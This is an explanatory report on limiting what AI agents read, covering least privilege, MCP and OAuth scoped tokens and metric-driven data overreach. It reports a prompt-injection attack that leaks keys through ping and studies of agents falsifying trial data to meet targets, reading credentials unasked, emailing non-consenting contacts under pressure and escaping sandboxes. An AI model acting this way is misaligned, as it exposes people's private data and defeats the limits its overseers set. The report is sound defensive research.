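# Limiting what AI agents can read: least privilege and information-flow control against metric-driven data overreach

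## Background: what an agent reads, and what it means to limit it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The tools may search a database, open files, browse the web or send email. People who deploy agents often score them on a metric, such as the share of tests their code passes or the share of customers who stay. Any data that raises the score then becomes worth reading, even if the task does not require it. Metric-driven data overreach means reading or using such unneeded data to raise the score.

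Engineers can limit what an agent reads in several ways. They can narrow the agent's credential (the token, key or password that opens a system to whoever presents it) or grant permissions for one task at a time. They can remove fields from records before the model sees them, or attach labels to data that restrict where it may go. They can also keep the data away from the model that chooses the actions. Most of these designs are meant to stop an outsider who plants instructions where the agent will read them. Only some of them also work when nobody is attacking and the agent's own objective leads it to the data.

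### A renewal campaign

Suppose a subscription company tells an agent to send renewal offers to 50 customers and scores it on the share who renew. Each customer's record has 12 fields. The task needs four of them: customer number, plan, renewal date and list price. The other eight include payment failures, transcripts of support conversations, and a note about a disability.

The 50 records hold 600 values, and the task needs 200. The other 400 could be useful to an agent scored this way. Payment failures help predict who is about to leave, and the transcripts show who is angry and about what. The disability note might identify a customer who would find it hard to switch to a competitor and will therefore renew without a discount. Nobody has tampered with the database, and every record in it is accurate.

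### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Applied to the renewal task, the same cycle would run like this:

1. The agent program assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the manager's request to send 50 offers.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as fetching the first customer's record.
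3. The agent program runs the call.
4. It appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user and asks for no further tool.

A model's context is the text it has available when it chooses its next step. Before the first tool call in Codex, the context already contains configuration files, instructions collected from several places, and the name of the working folder. Tool results supply the rest, which can be a lot of text because one user request can set off hundreds of calls.

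Information that enters an agent's context tends to stay there. Each new prompt in Codex begins with the entire previous prompt so that the provider can reuse earlier computation, and the history carries over when the user sends a second request. If the agent fetches a disability note with the first customer's record, the note is still in the context when the model writes the fiftieth offer. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a smaller set of items. According to Bolin, one of these is an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the original conversation, so shortening the context is not a reliable way to make an agent forget what it has read.

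### Which system decides whether a read succeeds

The model produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and other programs act on that text, so the model opens nothing itself. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

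The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. A host runs the agent and keeps the conversation. It creates a client for each outside system, and each client talks to exactly one server, which provides access to the data. In the protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server, and the server's response goes back through the client to the model.

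The data server decides whether the read succeeds. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) has the client attach an access token to every request. A separate authorization server issued that token earlier, typically after the user approved the access. The data server checks that the token is valid, that it is intended for this server, and that its scope, the list of resources and operations it permits, covers the request. An invalid or expired token gets error 401, and a token with too narrow a scope gets error 403. If the checks pass, the data goes into the context.

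These checks do not always apply. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and servers that communicate with the agent through a local process take their credentials from their environment. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox that limits access to files and the network, but tools from protocol servers are outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

By design, servers receive only the information they need, and the full conversation stays with the host. This protects the user's conversation from the servers, but it also limits what even a carefully built server can check. The customer database receives a token and a request for a record, but not the manager's instruction, so it can verify that the token covers support transcripts but not whether a renewal offer needs them. Meanwhile, the results from every server collect in a single context.

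Surapani and colleagues trace the difficulty to a split among four parties that older software tended to keep together. In the renewal case, the manager asked for the campaign, the model picks the record, the host program holds the token and the database returns the data. Security researchers call the resulting failure a confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses authority that the person making the request may not have for that operation. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a permission check at each tool call, including reads, which a designer might otherwise assume are harmless.

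### Reading, using and disclosing

An agent can read, use and disclose data, and these are three separate actions. It reads data when a tool result brings the data into its context. It uses data when the data changes what the agent does next. It discloses data when it passes the data to someone else in an email, a web request or a shared file.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined access as "the ability to make use of information", which treats reading and using as one act. It used a separate word, confinement, for letting a borrowed program have data while ensuring that the program cannot release them. Treating reading and using as one act does little harm with an ordinary program, because an engineer can inspect the code and see what it does with a data field, but nobody can yet inspect a language model that way with any confidence.

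The disability note shows why the merger matters for agents. Suppose the agent reads the note, concludes that the customer is unlikely to leave, and emails an offer at full list price. The email contains only a plan, a date and a price, so a filter that searches outgoing mail for medical information finds nothing, even though the agent misused the note to choose the price.

Blocking the read also prevents the other two acts. Once an agent has read the information, a different control is needed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes sandboxing, which governs whether an agent can access information, from information-flow control, which governs where that information may go afterwards.

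| Design | What it mainly governs | In the renewal case |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped credentials | Reading | The token opens the customer table but not the store of support transcripts |
| Permissions for each task | Reading, along with other tool calls | The agent may fetch these 50 records and no others |
| Removing or masking fields | Reading | The tool returns four fields out of 12 |
| Withholding tests and grading data | Reading | The agent cannot open the figures from which the company computes its score |
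| Labels that travel with data | Disclosing, and using where it ends in a tool call | A rule stops any email that draws on the disability note |
| Separating the acting model from the data | Using, in the choice of tool calls | A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the transcripts |

The controls in the last two rows do not prevent every use of the data. A rule that inspects tool calls acts only when the agent makes one, and a second model that reads the transcripts may still return an answer influenced by them.

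### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its current job requires. Jerome Saltzer stated it in 1974 in a paper on Multics, an early system that let many people share one computer. He wrote that every program and every privileged user should use "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job" (quoted in lecture slides by Seamons, 2017). A year later, Saltzer and Schroeder extended the rule from privileged users to all users and listed it among eight design principles.

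Saltzer and Schroeder argued that narrow privileges limit the damage from an accident or an error. They also reduce the ways privileged programs can interact, so unintended uses of privilege become rarer, and they leave fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the military rule of "need-to-know" as an example. In practice, enforcing least privilege depends largely on two of their other principles, which are that a system should refuse access unless some rule permits it and that it should check every access to every object.

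The hard step in applying the rule to an agent is working out from the task which fields it needs. Somebody had to do that for the renewal agent before the rule could limit it to 50 records and four fields. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android, the phone operating system. An Android developer writes an app for a fixed set of tasks, selects its permissions from a list and presents them to the user at installation. Anyone with the code can check whether the app needs those permissions. An agent has no such developer or code, and works instead from a sentence written by a user.

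Their example is a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, that the job is done. The agent should be allowed to open that issue and write in its comment box, but not to touch anything else in the user's session. Nobody could have written this policy before the user gave the instruction. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change, but the agent's context already holds text from the page, some of it perhaps written by strangers. Clearing the context is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

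An agent may also discover some of the steps it needs only partway through a task. Issue 745 may depend on another issue, which the agent learns only by reading the first. Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that agents can need further privileges as they learn more. In the renewal case, the thirty-first customer might be on a plan that the company has withdrawn, and the agent would need the catalogue of current plans, which nobody thought to include.

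A policy can therefore err by over-granting, which gives a task access it does not need, or by under-granting, which withholds access it does need. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a standing conflict between the two, because more access tends to help an agent perform, while least privilege requires limiting access. Relying on a score adds to the pressure to grant more access. Under-granting quickly leads to unsent offers, while over-granting leaves the renewal rate unchanged or improves it, so a manager who watches only that rate will keep loosening the permissions.

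In May 2026, researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research and endorsed a version of the rule in which the limit changes with the task. An agent should have only the capabilities that its current task and context require. Any increase should need explicit authorisation, so that the agent does not simply inherit whatever broad permissions it received at deployment. This is more demanding than the 1975 rule because it requires a mechanism, other than the agent's own account of what it needs, that tracks the task as it changes.

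### Prompt injection, and agents that nobody has attacked

Prompt injection means planting instructions in data that an agent reads in order to take over its behaviour. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as a single stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attacker hid instructions in a code file, telling the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and then run ping, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for ping. The agent put the keys into the address it pinged, and looking up that address sent them to the attacker's server.

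Filtering out every instruction in the data would break the agent, because agents often need to follow instructions they read. A tool's documentation, for example, is meant to change how the agent behaves. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish wanted instructions from injected ones by where the text came from and how large a change it causes. Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a way around authorization, in which the agent acts on untrusted text with the user's authority. An inbox is the clearest case, since the agent has permission to read it and any stranger can send a message to it.

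This threat motivated most of the designs in the table. It also shows why limits on reading are rarely enough on their own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies all eleven of the real attacks it examines as failures of information flow, and six of them also as failures of least privilege.

No attacker is manipulating the renewal agent. A design that distrusts text from outside sources therefore has nothing to catch when every record comes from the company's own database, but a design that limits which fields the agent can open works regardless of why the agent tries to open them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that security requirements should apply whether a forbidden action stems from manipulation, a model's error or a misaligned objective, although the attacks it analyses all come from outside.

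Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished protection from features that only prevent mistakes, and held that a safeguard has little value as protection if a user can deliberately bypass it. A sentence in the prompt asking the agent to leave the support transcripts alone is such a safeguard, because the token still gives access to them. A server that refuses the request provides protection in their sense, provided that someone has specified what it must refuse. If the company's policy permits all 12 fields, the server will check every request correctly and still return all 600 values.

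## Why an agent scored on a number reads more than its task needs

If the customer database will return all 12 fields of a record, the renewal agent chooses whether to fetch four or all 12. An agent that only maximises its score has no reason to stop at four. As long as reading more fields doesn't itself reduce the score, the extra information cannot lower the agent's expected score, because the agent can ignore it and send the same offer. If the information helps the agent find a better offer for some customers, the expected score rises.

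The mathematician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. He was answering a philosopher's question about why someone betting on horses should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

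### What the payment history is worth

Suppose 30% of customers are in financial distress, and only the payment history shows which ones. The company has two renewal offers, and customers respond to them differently.

| Offers sent | Renewals among customers not in distress (70%) | Renewals among customers in distress (30%) | Overall renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A to everyone | 70% | 20% | 55% |
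| Offer B to everyone | 50% | 60% | 53% |
| Offer A to customers not in distress, offer B to the rest | 70% | 60% | 67% |

An agent that cannot tell the groups apart does best by sending everyone offer A, for an expected renewal rate of 55%. An agent that reads the payment history can match the offer to the customer, which raises the expected rate to 67%. Over 50 customers, that is 33.5 expected renewals instead of 27.5.

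Good's proof makes the same comparison in general terms. Let f(j, k) be the amount that choice j adds to the expected score from cases where the evidence turns out to be k. Offer A adds 0.49 from customers who are not in distress (70% of 70%) and 0.06 from those who are. Offer B adds 0.35 and 0.18. Without reading, the agent must make one choice for all cases, so it adds up each offer's contributions and takes the larger total. After reading, it takes the larger contribution in each case and adds those up. The second procedure can never give less than the first:

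Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Here the left side is 0.49 + 0.18 = 0.67 and the right side is 0.55. The two sides are equal when the same choice is best whatever the evidence shows. If offer B renewed only 15% of distressed customers, offer A would be best for everyone, and the payment history would not help the agent choose.

Inconclusive evidence can also help. Suppose the payment history flags 80% of distressed customers and mistakenly flags 10% of the others. Sending offer B to flagged customers and offer A to the rest still yields about 63%. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to decision makers who remain unsure what they observed, as an agent might be after reading an ambiguous support transcript.

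Reading one more field takes the renewal agent a little computing and perhaps another tool call. The agent gains by reading unless these and any penalty together outweigh 12 points of renewal rate. A company could try to add a penalty through audits, cancelling the campaign's whole score whenever it catches the agent reading payment histories. The agent would still do better by reading unless the company caught it at least 18% of the time (67% × 0.82 is about 55%).

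The agent's calculation includes only what the score includes, which leaves out the customers' privacy. Schurz discusses a similar conflict in *The requirement of total evidence*, between Good's proof, which favours using all the evidence, and anti-discrimination rules under which a selector should disregard facts such as an applicant's sex. A rule of that kind has to come from outside the score.

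### Which fields an optimiser would gain from reading

A designer can work out before deployment which fields an agent would have an incentive to read. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node stands for the agent's decision, one or more for its score, and the rest for facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent knows that fact when it decides.

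A fact has value of information if the best expected score the agent can reach is strictly higher when it observes the fact than when it does not. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), used the term "observation incentive". The test needs only the arrows, without any probabilities, and applies to facts that the decision does not itself affect:

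1. Add an arrow from the fact to the decision, as if the agent could see the fact.
2. Treat the decision and everything else the agent observes as known.
3. Look for an open path between the fact and the score that the decision affects. A known fact closes a path if it is a link in a causal chain or a common cause of its two neighbours. A common effect closes a path unless the agent knows that effect or one of its consequences.
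4. If every path is closed, the fact has no value to the agent. If a path is open, the fact has value under at least some probabilities consistent with the diagram.

In the renewal case, financial distress causes failed payments and also affects whether the customer renews. The path from failed payments through distress to renewal is open, so the agent could improve its score by reading the payment history. The customer number has no path to renewal if the company assigns numbers at random, but the agent still needs it to send the offer. The fields that pass the test therefore differ from the fields the task needs. Overreach is most likely in fields that could improve the score but that the task doesn't need.

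Removing one field may still leave the agent with an incentive to read others. If distressed customers also mention money in support conversations, the agent can infer distress from the transcripts even after the company deletes the payment history. A yes/no flag for distress would remove the incentive to infer it from either source, but it would also give the agent the fact that the company may have wanted to withhold.

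Everitt and colleagues show a related effect in an example where a university predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's grades, and gender affects neither. An optimal predictor doesn't need gender but does use the school, so its predictions can respond to race even though race is not an input. Removing the school from the inputs prevents this.

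The test is better at showing that a field has no value to the agent than at showing that it has some. The diagram looks the same whether offer B persuades 60% or 15% of distressed customers to renew, but the payment history is valuable only in the first case. A finding of no value also depends on a correct diagram. If the designer forgets that a disability can make it harder to switch providers, the test will wrongly show that the disability note has no value. The proofs cover a single decision by an optimal agent. Everitt and colleagues note that analysts can treat an entire policy as one decision, but a complete diagram is hard to draw for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls.

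### Where language models depart from the argument

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion false as a general claim and examines the assumptions behind the proof. The proof assumes that reading does not itself change the outcome. If the company notifies customers whenever someone opens their file, and some of them cancel in annoyance, the agent loses renewals by reading. The proof also assumes that the agent maximises its expected score and updates its beliefs correctly on what it reads.

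Language models meet these conditions only roughly, because they can't always ignore useless information as an optimiser can. A transcript that a model has fetched stays in its context and may distract it, so extra reading could lower a weak model's score. A model that handles long contexts well is closer to the optimiser in the proof, so the incentive to read should grow as models improve.

A model may also have goals other than improving the number. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the instruction was either to export raw user records or to anonymise them, and the code contained comments arguing for the opposite. The researchers ran each version ten times on each of three models.

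GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often disobeyed the instruction to export raw records when the comments urged privacy, but they almost never disobeyed the instruction to anonymise. Grok Code Fast 1 erred in the other direction, exporting records without anonymising them after reading comments such as one that blamed lost accuracy on the removal of demographic data. The experiment measured how agents pass data on, not how they read it, and the researchers planted the comments. Still, it suggests that training can give a model a preference for privacy that works against a metric, and that this preference varies between models.

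### Four causes of the same read

A log entry can show that the renewal agent opened a payment history, but not why. The agent may have opened it to improve its score. It may have carelessly requested the full record when it needed only four fields. It may have misread its scope and assumed that a renewal campaign covers the whole customer table. Or it may have followed an instruction that someone planted in a support transcript. The agent should respond differently under each of these causes when an experimenter changes one condition and holds the rest fixed.

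| Cause | Change that should reduce the extra reading |
|---|---|
| The metric | Remove the score, or make the extra data useless for raising it |
| Carelessness | Make the narrow request the easy one, for example with a tool that returns four fields by default |
| Misread scope | State exactly which data the task covers |
| Prompt injection | Remove the text that an outsider planted |

The causes can also combine. An agent trying to raise its score may interpret an ambiguous instruction broadly because doing so helps. A clearer instruction would then reduce the overreach, even though the metric helped cause it.

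### Breaking rules to reach a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a performance target leads agents to break rules they were given. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in simulated workplaces, 19 of them in healthcare and drug trials, and none involves an attacker. Each scenario gives the agent a role, ethical or legal constraints, a multi-step task, and a computer with files and a command line.

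Every scenario has two versions with the same files and tools. In the mandated version, the user tells the agent to make sure it reaches the target. In the incentivised version, the user only explains what depends on reaching it. Four language models scored the severity of each run from 0 to 5, with no model judging its own runs. Li and colleagues counted a median score of 3 or more as a violation.

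| Model | Incentivised | Mandated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% | 28.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5% | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
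| Qwen3.6 27B | 42.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% |

Models often broke the rules without an explicit order. Across the paired runs, they did so in both the mandated and incentivised versions 109 times, only in the mandated version 50 times, and only in the incentivised version 30 times. Ignorance of the rules does not explain most of these violations. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own violations, seven of the 11 models with violations recognised at least 82% of them as unethical.

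These results support one premise of the argument, that a target can outweigh a stated rule, but they provide much less evidence about reading. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. It overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 so that they would pass. The agent was allowed to read the data it falsified, so limits on reading would not have prevented this.

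Both versions of every scenario contain a target, so the benchmark does not show how often the same models would break the same rules without one. The setting also mattered a great deal. Models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal, although the two tasks were technically almost identical.

### Overreach with no score at stake

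Coding agents also overstep on ordinary requests that don't reward it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count an action as overeager if the request did not authorise it and it either changes something or reads a location that the scenario marks as sensitive, such as a folder of login keys or the command history. They ran 500 scenarios on Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, for about 7,500 runs in total, and logged the agents' internal file reads as well as their shell commands.

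They also tested the effect of telling the agent its limits. For each of 76 scenarios, they wrote two prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorised. Removing the statement raised the share of scenarios in which Claude Code overstepped from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax M2.7. Because only the statement changed, the comparison isolates misread scope better than it isolates the other causes.

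The size of the effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand as a pilot and treat the increase as an upper bound. When they repeated the MiniMax runs that lacked the statement, using a different random seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. The full set of 500 scenarios also varied the prompt style, the files and other features. In that set, the gap for GLM-4.6 between no statement and an explicit one shrank to 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

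The scenarios closest to data overreach involve credentials, and their traps include searching the command history for passwords. In one repetition of the benchmark, Claude Code triggered such traps in 26.7% of runs, Codex CLI in 16.7%, OpenHands in 10.0% and Gemini CLI in 9.3%. No metric in these tasks rewards the extra access. Qu and colleagues explicitly treat reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a score, as a separate problem.

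*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, searched for the scenarios most likely to make agents overreach. It ran 20 combinations of agent product and model 500 times each, using software to steer later runs towards the kinds of scenario that had already triggered overreach. Agents overreached in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, with rates from 4.8% to 57.2% depending on the combination. These figures measure how often the method can provoke overreach, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

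One SNARE scenario shows how an agent can complete a task while reading too much. A user asks the agent to migrate an old database to a new design and reuse the existing configuration. The agent opens a settings file containing live production credentials and copies them into the migration script, though it could have referred to them by variable name without seeing them. All four combinations of agent and model in the paper's illustration leaked credentials this way. The instruction to reuse the configuration partly justifies opening the file, so the leak reflects unclear scope as much as carelessness.

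The agent product accounted for 56% of the explained variation in SNARE and the model for 21%, with the rest due to particular pairings. The product mattered more than the model in both studies, but a different product ranked safest in each. With Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands overstepped in 1.1% of runs in the first study and 42.8% in SNARE. Part of this gap may be because SNARE counts any unrequested addition or deletion of files, which the first study did not. Neither ranking is a reliable basis for a company's choice of agent product.

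Research on access control has paid little attention to agents that overstep when given a harmless request. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers on the security of the systems that coding agents run in, and none of the access-control papers among them addressed this behaviour.

### A manager who wants a bigger number

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) describes the experiment most similar to the renewal campaign. An agent at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager had to send quarterly updates to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. The contact database held 415 invented records, and in the main version only 14 people met all three conditions. A simulated manager then complained up to six times that there were too few recipients, but never named an ineligible group or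 lifted a condition.

Voroshilov recorded the agent's searches separately from its emails, so reading can be distinguished from acting. In ten runs without pressure, the agent searched on all three conditions at its first step. Under pressure, it dropped at least one condition from a search in all 15 runs, even though its instructions stated all three. These wider searches returned up to 213 ineligible contacts.

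Stating the conditions had a much larger effect on whom the agent emailed. After six complaints, it contacted ineligible people in four of 15 runs when its instructions stated the conditions, and in 13 of 15 when they said only that it helped with client communications. The paper's summary gives two runs instead of four, but that figure comes from a test with three complaints. In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, so at least 206 were ineligible. Of the 220, 131 (60%) had no demonstrable consent. Voroshilov puts that share at 94%, which matches the proportion who were ineligible for any reason.

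This is better evidence of metric-driven reading than the coding studies offer, because pressure for a larger number changed the searches even when the scope was explicit. It does not completely rule out that the agent misread its scope, since one message told it to use what was in the system and do what it could. But the agent often considered that interpretation, rejected it in writing, and kept running wider searches.

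What the agent read also depended on the manager's complaint. When the manager called the emails dull and mentioned material in the document store, the agent opened a sales presentation for a new fund in 17 of 20 runs. It did not widen its audience, and none of the promotional content reached an email.

Voroshilov concludes that the agent drops whichever condition it gains most by dropping and that legal weight plays no part, but the data do not fully support this. In the version with 14 eligible people, dropping the investor condition expanded the pool to 94 and dropping consent expanded it to 140, yet the agent kept consent and dropped the investor condition. In another version, dropping the investor condition yielded only 19 people, against 140 for consent, and the agent dropped consent in all 15 runs. An agent that only maximised the pool would have dropped consent both times. This agent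 seems to have given consent some weight until keeping it meant a much smaller pool.

Voroshilov then tested controls on the agent with the vague instructions. No run retrieved or contacted anyone out of scope when the agent had a stated purpose repeated at every turn, a search tool that enforced the three conditions, a log, and a check before each email. Without the limit on the search tool, the agent retrieved ineligible records in 11 of 15 runs but emailed none of those people. The written purpose was enough to prevent the emails, but only the restricted tool reliably kept the agent from reading ineligible records.

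The study covers one invented firm. Most runs used DeepSeek's chat model, and two used GPT-4o. Voroshilov alone judged the violations and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

### Reaching outside a sandbox

Anthropic has tested what its models do when data they are not supposed to use would help them finish a task. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%. Two earlier models, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, did so in 21% and 39%.

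The outside data would help the model succeed at its task, which gives it a clear reason to access them, so the test resembles metric-driven overreach more closely than a request to tidy a folder does. The published rates do not distinguish that motive from carelessness or a misunderstanding of the boundary. Telling them apart would require matching scenarios in which the outside data were useless. The fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour considerably within a family of models. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

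## Scoped credentials: limiting what the agent's identity can open

An agent that would gain from extra data still can't read it if the server refuses the request. Whether the server refuses depends mostly on the credential sent with the request. For online services, that credential is often an access token issued under OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing a password. The Model Context Protocol, whose current version dates from July 2026, bases its authorization rules on OAuth.

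### One request from start to finish

Suppose the renewal agent connects to the customer database for the first time. Under the rules of the Model Context Protocol, the exchange runs like this:

1. The agent program's client for the database sends a request without a token. The server refuses with error 401. Its reply should name the scope that the request needs, such as `customers:read`, and tells the client where to find the authorization server.
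2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server and opens an approval page in the manager's browser. The request names the scope and the one server that will receive the token.
3. The manager approves. The authorization server returns a temporary code, and the client exchanges it for an access token. The client must also present a secret that it never sent through the browser, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
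4. The client attaches the token to every request, and the database server checks it before returning any data.
5. If the agent later asks for something outside the scope, the server should return error 403 with a list of the scopes needed. The client can then request a broader token, which may require the manager's approval again, or give up.

In the first four steps, the model only chooses the tool call, so it cannot widen the token by itself. But it can trigger the fifth step. The refusal includes the permission needed to open the data, and the client's next request should combine the old scopes with the new ones, so the agent's access grows if the manager keeps approving. Under the protocol, clients should stop after a few failed attempts. This limits repeated requests but does not help the manager judge whether the first one was justified.

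The authorization server also decides how long the access token lasts. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells login software, describes the tokens as short-lived and tied to one server. But the client may receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a service that makes this exchange automatically for agents the company hosts. When tokens are refreshed this way, a short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen access token, but the agent keeps its access.

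Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can also outlast the task it was meant for or expire halfway through. If the 50 offers take ten minutes and the token lasts an hour, the agent can read customer records for 50 minutes after it stops needing them.

### What a scope leaves open

A scope is a short text label, and the server defines what it permits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists examples including `data:read`, `data:export` and `analysis:run`. A reporting agent might hold `data:read` and `analysis:run` but not `data:export`. The sample program checks the token's list for the required label and rejects the request if the label is missing. It does not check which records the agent requests, which fields they contain or what the request is for.

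The renewal agent's token has the scope `customers:read`, so it passes this check for every record in the customer table. If the table holds 20,000 customers with 12 fields each, the agent can read 240,000 values, but its task needs only 200. The token keeps the agent out of payroll and other systems, but it still gives access to the payment histories in the customer table, and using those could raise the expected renewal rate from 55% to 67%.

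The company could define a narrower scope that covers only the four necessary fields, but this works only if the server removes the other eight before replying. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that finer scopes cannot solve the problem in general. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the bank can ask the user to permit transfers, but an ordinary scope doesn't specify the amount or recipient. Adding scopes for different amounts and recipients quickly produces too many combinations. Some values are also not known when the user gives approval, as when the task is to transfer a quarter of the balance the bank reports.

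Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can include specific values, such as the $100 and Bob's name. Sharma and colleagues object that each call would then need its own approval, and that users who get repeated approval requests turn on automatic approval. In their tests, every call with a changed amount or recipient passed the ordinary scope check. They designed those calls to represent a compromised agent, but the result also applies to an uncompromised agent pursuing a score, because the check does not depend on the reason for the call.

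Default behaviour can widen a scope further, because the client requests every scope the server lists if the server's first refusal does not name one. Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* explains that general-purpose clients usually know too little about a service to choose scopes themselves. It therefore tells servers to advertise a small starting set, and it lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

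Many servers require no credential, so they have no scope to check. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers that agents could reach over the internet. Of these, 40.55% required no credential, 29.00% accepted a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers in a random sample appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records in a company's customer database, with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

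Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one security flaw in each. These were the servers they could register with automatically and test from start to finish, so they may not represent all OAuth servers. The flaws mainly help outsiders steal access. Missing authentication is more directly relevant to overreach, because a narrow token can't limit what an agent reads on a server that doesn't require a token.

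### Whose access the agent uses

A company can have the agent act as the manager, give the agent its own account, or issue it a token that covers only the campaign.

| Arrangement | What the renewal agent can open | What the database can log | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's full access | Everything the manager can open, including unrelated systems | The manager's name, as if the manager had made the request | When the manager's own access ends or someone revokes the agent's login |
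| A standing account for the agent | Whatever the company has granted for all the agent's tasks | The agent's name, but not necessarily who asked | When someone removes the account or its permissions |
| A short-lived token for one task | The systems and operations in the token's scope | The agent, the task and the manager, if the token records them | When the token expires, unless the client can renew it |

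The first arrangement is the easiest to set up and gives the agent access to the most data it could use to raise its score. A standing account lets the company restrict or suspend the agent without affecting the manager's access. But an agent that sends renewal offers on Monday and investigates billing complaints on Tuesday needs an account that covers both tasks, so it can also open the billing files on Monday.

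A token limited to one task avoids this, but the agent still needs a credential to request it. Surapani and colleagues recommend separating that credential from the authority to act. The credential proves which program is running and gives it no general access to data. The system grants the authority to act only after checking the user, the policy and the proposed call. Someone must still work out the right scope from the task.

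*AI Identity* (2026) explains why companies often end up with the broader arrangements. OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that one program calls one service. Agents often work long after the person has left and may call several services per task. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a broad, fixed key.

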